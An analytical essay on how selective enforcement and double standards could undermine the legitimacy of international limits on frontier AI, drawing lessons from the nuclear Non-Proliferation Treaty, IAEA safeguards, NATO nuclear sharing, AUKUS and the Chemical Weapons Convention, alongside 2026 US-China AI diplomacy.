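# Selective enforcement, double standards and legitimacy in international AI agreements

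## What selective enforcement means, and which AI limits it would concern

Selective enforcement means punishing some violators of a rule while sparing others whose conduct is comparable. In international politics, critics usually bring this charge against powerful states, which help write rules on weapons, trade or war crimes and press weaker states to follow them, but shield themselves and their allies from the consequences. The international limits on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that governments and researchers are now discussing would be open to the same charge. No binding treaty restricts the most capable systems, usually called frontier AI, so there is no enforcement record to examine. Most of the evidence comes from older regimes in nuclear non-proliferation, criminal justice, trade and public finance, and from some governments' existing controls on AI chips.

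### One violation in three states

Suppose a treaty forbids anyone to train an AI model with more than a set amount of computing power unless an international body has approved the safety plan. Developers in three states each carry out a forbidden training run, and the runs are equally large and dangerous. One state is a great power that helped to draft the treaty, one is its close ally, and one is non-aligned. A year later, the non-aligned state has lost its supply of advanced chips, the ally has received a private warning, and the great power has faced no penalty.

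The cause may lie in the treaty's rules. If they exempt the great power, its run broke no rule, and the agreement is a two-tier regime, which gives one class of states rights that it denies to the rest. The standard example is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which recognises five nuclear-armed states and forbids nuclear weapons to its other members.

States can be inspected unequally even under a treaty that sets the same rule for all of them. Suppose developers in each state carry out ten forbidden runs, and inspectors visit the unaligned state often, the ally occasionally and the great power only by invitation. They find nine runs in the unaligned state, five in the ally and two in the great power. If the treaty body then punishes every run it knows of, it will issue nine, five and two penalties respectively, and an auditor who checked only how it handled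 known cases would find no bias.

Even when the rule and the inspection are the same for all three runs, the body can respond to the violations differently, penalising one run although it knows of all three. This is selective enforcement in the strict sense. "Double standard" is a broader term for applying different rules, or one rule differently, to like cases without a relevant reason.

The distinction matters in practice because each inequality needs a different remedy. A fair penalty procedure doesn't help a state that the text puts in the lower class, and equal wording doesn't make inspectors visit the great power. All three inequalities affect legitimacy, the belief that a rule or institution ought to be obeyed, apart from fear of punishment or hope of gain. The legal scholar Thomas Franck used the term "compliance pull" for the pressure states feel to comply with a rule because they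 see it as legitimate. One possible source of legitimacy is procedural fairness, which depends on whether an institution hears the parties, treats like cases consistently, stays neutral and gives reasons for its decisions.

### Selectivity and discretion

An enforcer with limited means has to choose which cases to pursue. A treaty body with thirty inspectors cannot visit all of several hundred data centres, and a tax office that audits a few returns in a hundred is not unfair merely because it leaves the others alone. Discretion is justified when the choice rests on a reason connected with the purpose of the rule. For a forbidden training run, such reasons would include its size, the abilities of the resulting model, earlier breaches, and whether the developer reported itself and stopped when asked. They would not include an alliance, a trade deal or a useful vote at the United Nations.

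Most real disputes fall between those extremes. Trust could justify fewer inspections of an ally whose regulators publish their audits, since inspectors have better information, but only if an unaligned state with equally open regulators gets the same relief. Practicability is a harder case. The enforcer may spare a great power because sanctions would fail or would provoke a dangerous confrontation. That may well be prudent, but it still depends on the violator's strength, and a weak state cannot earn the same treatment by behaving well.

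In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review essay on global AI governance, Chesterman (2026) gives two examples of inconsistent reactions. Many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of lethal autonomous weapons because they sympathise with its defence against Russia, despite widespread fear that such weapons would become normal. And some international lawyers defended NATO's 1999 intervention over Kosovo as "illegal but legitimate", an argument that Russia later cited to support its annexation of Crimea and its 2022 invasion. A defender of Ukraine has a serious reply, that resisting an invasion is a relevant difference, but it would be stronger if governments had written the exception down beforehand, in terms that a state they disliked could also invoke. As the Kosovo case shows, others can claim an informal exception for themselves, and those who first used it then have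 trouble explaining why it does not apply.

States may also disagree about which cases are alike. In *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, an interview with Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, Goldberg says that governments in the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific) see AI's risks differently from the few countries that lead its development. Governments in the Global South also differ among themselves on AI. A treaty that covered only the dangers that worry the leading countries could be applied consistently and still look biased to other countries.

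### The limits under discussion

Proposals for international limits on AI mostly draw on four measures, and they differ a good deal in how much an outsider could check.

A training-compute threshold caps the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that a developer may use to train a model. The total is roughly the number of chips, multiplied by the operations each one sustains per second and the length of the run in seconds. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations in a hundred days. Enforcers like this measure because it depends on physical inputs (chips, electricity and time). But training compute is only a rough measure of danger, since better methods let later developers reach the same ability with less of it. A cap can also favour the leading developers. If it is set below what they have already used, it would bind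 everyone from then on, but they would keep their existing models unless the treaty made them withdraw them. Letting those who already have something keep it while forbidding others to acquire it is called grandfathering.

Chip tracking would follow each advanced chip from the factory to the data centre, using a register of owners and locations and perhaps hardware features that confirm a chip's location. The register would show where a large training run could take place, but not what anyone ran on the chips.

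Data-centre inspectors, on site or through monitoring equipment, would count the chips, compare electricity use with the declared work, and examine records of large jobs. The same building may hold a company's trade secrets, its customers' data and a defence ministry's projects, so almost any state could find a respectable reason to refuse entry. Powerful states are better able to keep refusing under pressure.

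Restrictions on dangerous research would forbid certain experiments, or the publication of certain methods, regardless of how much computing power was involved. One candidate is work on systems that build their own successors without human direction, which the British Prime Minister's Office called a "dangerous tipping point" in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Research restrictions are the hardest of the four limits to verify, because a small team leaves little physical trace and an accuser would have to rely on whistleblowers or intelligence. The states with the largest intelligence services would therefore make most of the accusations, and could choose which ones to make.

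### Why chips make some states easier to punish

The most capable AI models are trained and run on advanced chips, and American firms, above all Nvidia, design the leading chips. The US government can therefore punish many foreign developers by refusing an export licence, without inspectors or a court. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced processor Chinese buyers can obtain under licence, and that new US Commerce Department rules also cover Chinese organisations that rent computing in data centres abroad.

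In the hypothetical, the unaligned state buys its chips from suppliers whom the great power can control, so the great power can penalize it quickly and easily. The ally depends on the same suppliers, but penalizing it would mean punishing a partner and customers of the great power's own companies. No outside government has comparable leverage over the great power, although American chip designers rely on factories abroad, chiefly in Taiwan. How easy it is to penalize a state this way therefore depends on its place in the supply chain, regardless of how serious its violation is.

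This hold weakens as the buyer learns to make its own chips. TechRadar quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200 while Chinese firms build up a domestic supply, though he thinks that supply is many years behind. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) quotes President Donald Trump making a similar point about refusing to sell chips to the Chinese, saying "they'll make them themselves". Over time, chip controls are likely to work best against states with neither a chip industry nor a powerful ally.

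Other states are more likely to break a high training limit today. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned in November 2026 that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon lies with two countries and a limited number of companies, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. If the capacity for the largest training runs is similarly concentrated, a frontier limit would apply first to the states that are hardest for outsiders to punish.

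### Where things stood in December 2026

Chesterman writes that international rules on AI remain "overwhelmingly non-binding". He cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven states, the wealthy members of the G7, had joined all seven of the most important governance initiatives, while a hundred others had joined none. Any complaint that the rules are unequal would therefore start with the fact that some states had more say than others in writing them.

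The most direct negotiation is between the United States and China. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026, and that the talks left out chip export controls. After Chinese leader Xi Jinping's state visit that week, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which match closely except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. Neither quoted passage mentions limits, inspections or penalties. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear which incidents would justify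 using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that in mid-November the mechanism was not yet operational and the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

The US government has meanwhile opposed global AI governance. In September, a White House official said the United States would press the G20, the group of the largest economies, not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, 2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", in remarks carried by VOA, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

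Trump then announced on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", which KJZZ described as a new move for him. He did not specify their content, date or method of application. Bessent later added that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA noted that this understanding appeared in no written statement, and according to TechRadar, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A government can reject a world body with authority over its own developers and still accept a private bargain with its main rival. However, third states would have no voice in such a bargain and no means of checking it.

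Other governments want a wider agreement. At a summit in Barbados in late November, Guterres asked member states to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. French President Emmanuel Macron argued there that access to markets should depend on agreement to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government had signed, dpa-AFX reported. That condition would give the principles some force without a treaty, but how much would again depend on who needs whose market. On 30 November British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, including incident reporting and independent checks on developers. Britain hopes the G20 will sign it in November 2027, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The bilateral position could also change quickly, because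 in the first days of December Trump and Xi were about to meet for the fourth time in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

### The nuclear comparison and its limits

With no AI treaty to study, researchers turn most often to nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. Researchers see a resemblance because both technologies have civilian and military uses, could harm whole societies, and have set great powers racing. The nuclear regime also offers a working model of inspection in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and a way to control a technology through its scarce inputs, with advanced chips in the place of fissile material. The count of 43 is weak evidence of how many scholars find the comparison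 convincing, because Hatz selected works that use the nuclear case to make recommendations about AI. The review left out works that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory.

Critics whom she cites object that AI and nuclear weapons are too different, and three of the differences bear on enforcement. First, nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military device, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology used across the economy. A state can give up nuclear weapons and keep nuclear power, but accepting a low cap on computing may mean giving up part of its industrial future, so an unequal rule on AI would place a heavier burden on the states under the stricter limit than one on nuclear weapons does. Second, AI is digital and difficult to detect, which leaves more to the judgement of whoever monitors compliance. Third, private companies do much of the development,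 so a government would often be answering for a firm that it also regards as a national asset, and could shield a violation by declining to investigate.

Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the analogy is still useful, because we can also learn from nuclear policies that would fail for AI. For selective enforcement, the cautionary lessons are probably the most valuable. Several proposals in her review would have a club of advanced states restrict outsiders' access to chips, and she notes that this risks the kind of global stratification that critics already blame on the nuclear regime. She also reports Boudreaux and colleagues' contrast between the Baruch Plan of 1946 and the NPT. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority, because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. In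 their account, the unequal NPT became possible only later, once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop more states from acquiring the bomb.

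## Two classes of state in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The eleven articles of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, available on the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs website, set out the duties of two classes of state. Supporters describe the treaty as a bargain in which most states gave up the option of nuclear weapons and the few that had them agreed to work towards disarmament. How fair the bargain was depends partly on the treaty's wording and partly on what the nuclear powers have done since 1968.

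### Who belongs to which class

Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China, which first tested in 1964. Every other member is classed as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built nuclear weapons since. India, which first tested in 1974, could join only by giving up its weapons, and good conduct would not make it a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. Each of the five can also block any change to the definition, because Article VIII requires all of them to approve an amendment.

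Under Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make them. They may still help one another. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that Britain draws its submarine missiles from a pool it shares with the United States.

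Under Article II, the non-nuclear states promise not to make or receive nuclear weapons or seek help making them. Under Article III, they accept IAEA safeguards (inspections and accounting) on all their peaceful nuclear material, which the treaty does not require of the five nuclear-weapon states. In return, the non-nuclear states get a recognised right to civil nuclear technology, their neighbours' promise not to build nuclear weapons, and the disarmament clause in Article VI.

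An AI treaty could copy the NPT's cut-off date by licensing only those states whose developers had exceeded a training-compute threshold before a given day. This would be harder to apply, because other states could usually detect a nuclear explosion, but a developer can keep the size of a training run secret. Governments would therefore first have to agree on which states had passed the threshold in time, and any state near it would have a reason to exaggerate the size of its developers' training runs.

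### A duty to disarm with no deadline

Article VI commits every member to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament. The phrase "at an early date" applies only to the arms race. A nuclear power can therefore argue that it is obliged to negotiate but not to achieve results, and that the other members have the same obligation.

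The non-nuclear states' duties are much more specific. Original members had to start negotiating their safeguards agreements within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and each agreement had to take effect within 18 months of the start of negotiations. The IAEA can report a violator to the UN Security Council, where the five nuclear-weapon states hold the permanent seats. No inspector checks compliance with Article VI, and the treaty sets no penalty for breaking it.

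This imbalance goes back to the negotiations. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in August 1967 that mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Non-aligned governments objected, and the following January the superpowers added a disarmament article without a timetable. The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, according to a note in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), a reprint by the American Society of International Law. In the IAEA's published roll-call, Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against. India, Brazil and Argentina abstained, as did France, although the treaty put France in the privileged class. About a fifth of the states voting withheld their support, though the votes alone do not show why.

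Article X gave the non-nuclear states one source of leverage, because it required a conference after 25 years to decide whether to continue the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. They could have chosen fixed periods and tied each renewal to progress on disarmament. Instead, in May 1995 the members made the treaty permanent, alongside political commitments that included completing a ban on nuclear tests by 1996. Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty on time, but it has never entered into force.

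In July 1996 the International Court of Justice interpreted the disarmament duty more strongly, finding unanimously that states must bring disarmament negotiations to a conclusion as well as pursue them in good faith. But this was an advisory opinion, requested by the General Assembly, and such opinions do not bind states. Singh (1998) complained in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* that the established nuclear powers had all decried it.

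At the treaty's 2000 review conference, the five nuclear-weapon states accepted thirteen "practical steps", including an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. Another step was to preserve the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Russian missile defences. The United States withdrew from that treaty in 2002. Because the steps were political commitments, other members could protest but had no legal claim under them.

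In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had carried out 67 nuclear tests, tried to enforce the duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament. It filed applications at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed states. The Court can hear such a case only if the accused state has accepted its jurisdiction, and only Britain, India and Pakistan had done so in general terms. The other six did not consent, so the cases against them did not go ahead. In October 2016 the judges dismissed the remaining three cases because they found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed. They split eight to eight in the British case, and the Court's president decided it with a casting vote.

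The judges therefore never ruled on whether any nuclear power had broken its duty to negotiate. Only states that had accepted the court's jurisdiction had to answer the case, so the United States and Russia, which own most of the world's warheads, could stay away. A disarmament or capability-reduction clause in an AI treaty would have the same weakness unless states accepted a court's jurisdiction when they joined.

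### The arsenals in 2026

Kristensen and Korda estimate the following numbers of warheads for January 2026. The stockpile is the warheads each state could use, and the total also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

| State | First test | Stockpile | Total | Position under the NPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 3,700 | 5,042 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| Russia | 1949 | 4,400 | 5,420 | Nuclear-weapon state |
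| United Kingdom | 1952 | 225 | 225 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| France | 1960 | 290 | 370 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| China | 1964 | 620 | 620 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| India | 1974 | 190 | 190 | Never joined |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 170 | 170 | Never joined |
| North Korea | 2006 | 60 | 60 | Announced withdrawal in 2003 |
| Israel | None confirmed | 90 | 90 | Never joined |

The five recognised powers hold about 95% of the usable warheads. They can point out in their defence that the world total has fallen from around 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,200. But Kristensen and Korda write that it is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they had already retired. Kristensen and Korda's latest estimate of the usable stockpile is roughly 130 warheads higher than their previous one, mostly because they reassessed Russia's forces. New START, the last treaty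 limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

The procurement plans suggest that none of the five expects to disarm soon. The United States is replacing its land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, though its current land-based missile will stay in service until at least 2050 because the new one is delayed. It is also developing a nuclear sea-launched cruise missile, which Kristensen and Korda say directly violates a pledge it made in 1992. Russia is completing the replacement of its Soviet-era strategic forces. China added about 20 warheads in 2025 and will probably keep expanding its arsenal. Britain announced in 2021 that it would raise its warhead ceiling from 225 to 260 and stop publishing its numbers. France plans two more squadrons of nuclear-capable aircraft by 2035, which will require a larger stockpile.

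A government can maintain its weapons while negotiating to abolish them, so modernisation alone does not prove a breach of Article VI. But the five nuclear-weapon states are not negotiating, and now that the last bilateral limits have ended, they can offer little current evidence of good faith.

### The charge of "nuclear apartheid"

India made the best-known case against the two classes. In May 1998 it tested five nuclear devices, and Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, defended the tests in *Foreign Affairs*. He cited decades of Indian proposals for equal treatment, including a 1954 call to halt testing, a 1965 proposal for a non-discriminatory treaty and a 1988 plan to eliminate all nuclear weapons in phases. The nuclear powers had rejected most of them.

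His central argument was that Western governments, which kept nuclear weapons because they believed in deterrence, owed India a reason why deterrence would not work for India as well. He thought the treaty's permanent extension in 1995 made matters worse, because it legitimised the five arsenals for good. He wrote that India could have lived without openly building weapons if the world had not formally approved anyone else's.

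Singh's phrase, "a sort of international nuclear apartheid", referred to a wider division than the treaty's two classes, between countries protected by nuclear weapons, whether their own or an ally's, and countries with no such protection. He counted NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia as protected, although most of them are non-nuclear states under the treaty, and Africa and southern Asia as unprotected. He also complained that enforcement was selective, with nuclear powers facing no penalty when they assisted or condoned proliferation. His main example was China, which he accused of helping Pakistan's weapons programme.

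In a book chapter from Brookings (2016), Strobe Talbott, the American official who negotiated with Singh after the tests, also saw them as a manifestation of "long-festering differences" over the rules.

Singh's argument is stronger as a criticism of the treaty than as a defence of India's tests. If each state may have whatever its most heavily armed rival has, the same reasoning justifies Pakistan's bomb, which Pakistan tested two weeks later, and any number of others. An article in Himal, a South Asian magazine, objected instead that better relations with China and other neighbours had made India safer before the tests than it had been a decade earlier, and that India had long called deterrence "abhorrent". On this view, talk of fighting nuclear apartheid was a respectable cover for becoming a nuclear power.

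The political scientist Shampa Biswas takes the inequality seriously but does not accept India's remedy. In a 2001 article on "nuclear apartheid", she argued that the phrase points to a real racial hierarchy in world politics, but that the Hindu nationalist government's use of it hid exclusion within India. In an interview with Jadaliyya about her 2014 book *Nuclear Desire*, she calls herself a nuclear abolitionist and asks why a vast and expensive non-proliferation regime has brought the world nowhere near abolition.

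The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson focused on how people in the West defend the distinction. *Orientalism and the Arms Race* (Gusterson 1991) examines how they talk about Third World countries that want nuclear weapons. "Orientalism" is the literary scholar Edward Said's term for picturing non-Western peoples as irrational or immature. In a 2006 essay, *A Double Standard on Nuclear Weapons?*, Gusterson challenged four common arguments: that poor countries cannot afford the bomb, that deterrence between them would be unstable, that they lack the technical skill to keep it safely, and that they lack the political maturity to do so. He contends that all four assume "we" can be trusted and "they" cannot, and that the history of Western arsenals does not support this assumption.

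Some recent evidence supports him on technical skill. Kristensen and Korda report that a failed Russian missile test in 2025 badly damaged the launch site. They also report that British submarine patrols have reportedly lengthened from 60–70 days in the 1970s to 150–200 days, which may have contributed to errors and accidents. The established nuclear states are therefore a poor standard of safety, though a new one would not necessarily be safe.

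The 1967 date can be defended without appealing to trust. Every additional arsenal adds some risk of accident, theft or war, whoever owns it, so it makes sense to stop at the number already reached. Gusterson's criticism does not apply to this argument, but governments that use it have to admit that their own weapons are dangerous too, and then explain why they are not negotiating to give them up.

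### What non-nuclear states gain, and whether they consented

Defenders of the treaty say its critics overlook what the non-nuclear states do for one another. A country that gives up the bomb gains if its neighbours do the same, even if the five great powers never disarm. Argentina and Brazil, regional rivals that both had sensitive nuclear programmes, set up a joint inspection agency in 1991 and later joined the NPT, Brazil in the same year that India tested. Graham and Shaw (1998) similarly wrote that a belief that more nuclear-weapon states would harm international security contributed to the treaty's permanent extension at the 1995 conference. Thomas Graham had led the American campaign for that extension, but the reasoning fits what many non-nuclear states had at stake.

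This defence would be weaker for AI. Many countries could eventually have built a bomb, so each had reason to fear its neighbours and could offer its own restraint in exchange for theirs. If only a few states can train the most capable models, the others gain little from one another's restraint and would mainly want a treaty to restrain the leaders.

The NPT's wide membership is the simplest evidence that states found the bargain acceptable. Only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined. Of the 25 states that voted against the treaty or abstained in 1968, all but India later joined. Voluntary membership is also the main objection to the word "apartheid". States ratified the NPT themselves and may leave on three months' notice, whereas South Africa's government classified people by race and gave the majority no vote on the system and no way out of it.

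The non-nuclear-weapon states did consent to these terms, but not entirely freely. Under Article III, members may not supply nuclear material to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless it is under safeguards, so a state outside the treaty still faced controls on what it imported from members. A state that withdraws must give its reasons to the Security Council, where the five nuclear-weapon states hold vetoes. In 1995 the members could choose how long to extend the treaty, but not whether to keep the two classes. Even if consent had been entirely free, it would have been consent to the whole bargain, including the disarmament commitment in Article VI. Consent is therefore a good answer to the claim that unequal terms are illegitimate in themselves, but it does little to answer the claim that the nuclear powers have not kept their side.

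### NATO nuclear sharing

The two classes are hardest to tell apart in NATO. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the United States keeps 100 to 120 nuclear bombs at bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Türkiye and possibly Britain. All but Britain are non-nuclear-weapon states. American personnel keep custody of the bombs, but in a war some of the allies would deliver them with their own aircraft.

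Article I forbids the transfer of nuclear weapons "or control over such weapons" to anyone, "directly, or indirectly", and Article II forbids non-nuclear states to receive them. The American position, which Secretary of State Dean Rusk sent to the Senate in July 1968, is that stationing American bombs in allied countries transfers neither the weapons nor control over them in peacetime, and that control would pass only after a decision to go to war, when the treaty would no longer apply. Supporters add that Soviet negotiators knew of the arrangements and accepted the wording. Critics, including many non-aligned states, answer that the text has no exception for war and that an understanding between two superpowers cannot bind the other parties. They also object that allied pilots train in peacetime for a mission that Article II seems to rule out.

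The treaty's text supports the critics' point that it contains no exception for wartime. The American reading of peacetime custody is more plausible, since a bomb that only Americans can release is not obviously under Belgian control. No court has settled the question.

Russia spent years condemning NATO for stationing nuclear weapons in non-nuclear-weapon states, then cited the practice in 2023 as a precedent for placing its own in Belarus. As it had with Kosovo, Russia used a Western exception to justify its own conduct. President Alexander Lukashenko claimed in December 2024 that dozens of the weapons had arrived, but Kristensen and Korda found no conclusive public evidence of warheads in Belarus as of January 2026.

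Custody and control would be harder to separate for AI than for nuclear weapons. A company can keep a model on servers in its own country while an allied government uses it remotely for military work, so the ally gains the capability without receiving the model. A treaty that banned only transfers of models would allow this, and states with powerful allies would benefit most.

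## Who is inspected and who is exempt

Because the NPT requires safeguards only in the non-nuclear-weapon states, the five nuclear-weapon states decide for themselves how much to show inspectors.

### Full safeguards and voluntary offers

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a non-nuclear-weapon state declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. The IAEA checks this inventory, and the state reports later changes. Inspectors measure the material, seal containers, install cameras and compare buildings with their declared designs. The agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025 and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

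*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recounts how the IAEA's safeguards system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. After inspectors discovered the extent of Iraq's weapons programme in 1991, the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which gives the agency more information and "complementary access" to more locations. At the end of 2023, 136 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. Another 45 had only the safeguards agreement, some because they refuse the protocol on principle.

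A nuclear-weapon state instead makes a "voluntary offer". It gives the IAEA a list of eligible facilities, the IAEA chooses some of them to inspect, and the state may later withdraw material from safeguards. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) counts ten selected facilities across the five nuclear-weapon states. A Japan Atomic Energy Agency bulletin gives the same number for 2024, when the IAEA worked at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations worldwide. The disarmament website Hiroshima for Peace places three of the ten for 2022 in France, three in Britain, two in China, and one each in Russia and the United States. The United States has more than ninety power reactors, but its one selected facility was a storage site. The IAEA doesn't publish how many inspections it makes in these states, so outsiders cannot measure the full difference in treatment.

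The gap exists partly because the NPT sets different rules for different states. Moving civilian plutonium into a bomb would break the treaty in Japan but not in China, so inspectors at a Chinese reactor could not find that violation. The IAEA therefore selects facilities in nuclear-weapon states for reasons such as testing new equipment, or saving money by checking material before its export to a non-nuclear state. An AI treaty with one training limit for everyone would not excuse unequal inspection in this way, because an oversized run would be a violation anywhere.

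The voluntary offers responded to a complaint about fairness. Secretary of State Colin Powell's report to the president, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), traces the American offer to a pledge by Lyndon Johnson in 1967. Other industrial countries feared that inspections would raise their costs and expose their trade secrets while American companies escaped both. Powell called the offer critical to winning over countries such as Germany and Japan. Only one American site was selected for inspection in 2022, so the offer can't have equalised the burden much.

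Among the non-nuclear states, the IAEA's treatment looks more even. When it concludes that a state has no undeclared nuclear material, it can reduce routine inspections there. Seventy states had reduced inspections in 2023, including Germany, Japan, Cuba and Viet Nam, so alliance with the United States is evidently not a condition. States with very little nuclear material can have most of the usual checks suspended under a separate protocol. The IAEA considers the original version of that protocol a weakness in its inspection system and no longer draws conclusions about states that still use it.

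### The American national-security exclusion

All five nuclear-weapon states have accepted Additional Protocols, but each wrote its own version. *A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States* (Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues, 2009) compares these versions with the model text that binds non-nuclear states.

| State | Information it declares | Complementary access | Wide-area environmental sampling |
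|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Everything in the model, subject to a security exclusion | Yes, subject to the same exclusion | Yes, subject to the same exclusion |
| United Kingdom | Mainly work for or with non-nuclear states | Yes | Only to help check a non-nuclear state |
| France | Mainly work for or with non-nuclear states | Yes | No |
| Russia | Mainly work for or with non-nuclear states | No | No |
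| China | Mainly work for or with non-nuclear states | No | No |

The American text is the closest to the model, but it lets the government exclude any activity "with direct national security significance" and related places and information. In his report, Powell claims "sole discretion" for the government over when to do so, and Uribe and colleagues note that the United States does not have to justify its decision to the IAEA or other members.

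The United States also has a wider right to "managed access", under which the host admits inspectors but hides sensitive things from them, for instance by covering equipment or restricting their route. Every state with the protocol may use managed access to protect commercial secrets, safety or information that would help someone build a bomb. The United States may also use it for national security, which Powell's report describes as a right "not available to non-nuclear-weapon states" such as Germany and Japan, although they have military secrets too.

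American officials must give one another reasons for excluding inspectors. Under the Defense Department's procurement rules, DFARS, a programme manager whose contractor must report to the IAEA either works out how to admit inspectors or sends a treaty office a written case for excluding them. Congress has also limited inspections by law. *22 U.S.C. § 8152* bars wide-area sampling unless the president finds, among other things, that it is necessary to help the IAEA detect undeclared activities in a non-nuclear state. Another section of the U.S. Code, *IAEA inspections and visits*, requires American officials to accompany inspectors at all times and excludes inspectors from countries that the United States lists as supporters of terrorism.

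Weaker states restrict inspectors as well. In 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several experienced inspectors, and the IAEA complained that this directly and seriously affected its work. The IAEA had more reason to object to Iran's restrictions than to American ones, because its inspectors were checking that Iran complied with a duty not to build nuclear weapons, and the United States has no such duty.

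### Submarine fuel and AUKUS

Non-nuclear states also have an exemption. The NPT bars them from having nuclear weapons but not from other military uses of nuclear energy, so paragraph 14 of the standard safeguards agreement lets a state remove material from ordinary safeguards while using it for a purpose such as fueling a submarine. The state must promise not to use the material in weapons, tell the IAEA how much is involved, and make an arrangement with the agency.

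No state had used the provision when Australia, Britain and the United States announced their AUKUS partnership in September 2021. Australia plans to buy American nuclear-powered submarines and then build its own with Britain. The submarines' reactors run on highly enriched uranium, and each will contain enough for several bombs. Australia says that the fuel will arrive in sealed units, that Australia will not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and that the IAEA will be able to confirm that no material is missing. It began negotiating an arrangement with the agency in 2023.

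China and Russia objected to the submarine project. Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* quotes Russia's statement at the UN that the project was not directly prohibited by the treaty but "could set a very negative precedent for the implementation of IAEA safeguards". Both governments have strategic reasons to oppose the submarines, but the worry about precedent doesn't depend on their motives. Iran told the IAEA in 2018 that it intended to develop naval nuclear propulsion, and few Western governments would accept Iran removing tonnes of uranium from ordinary safeguards for that purpose.

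Australia can point to relevant differences between itself and Iran, which enriches its own uranium and has unresolved disputes with inspectors. Brazil is a better test of even-handedness. It is building a nuclear-powered submarine, has no hostile relationship with the inspectors, and has also begun discussing an arrangement. But it enriches its own uranium and has not accepted the Additional Protocol. If the IAEA asks more of Brazil than of Australia, it will need to base the extra demands on those facts and make the same demands of any other state in the same position.

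### Equal rules in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, places the same obligations on all 193 members. Each must declare and destroy any chemical weapons and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

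The United States passed a law that weakened the equal treatment of members under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 allows the president to deny an inspection that may threaten national security, and forbids sending samples collected in the United States to foreign laboratories for analysis. Supporters of the sampling rule wanted to protect the chemical industry's secrets. But the convention contains no matching exemption, and other members could pass similar laws and cite the American example.

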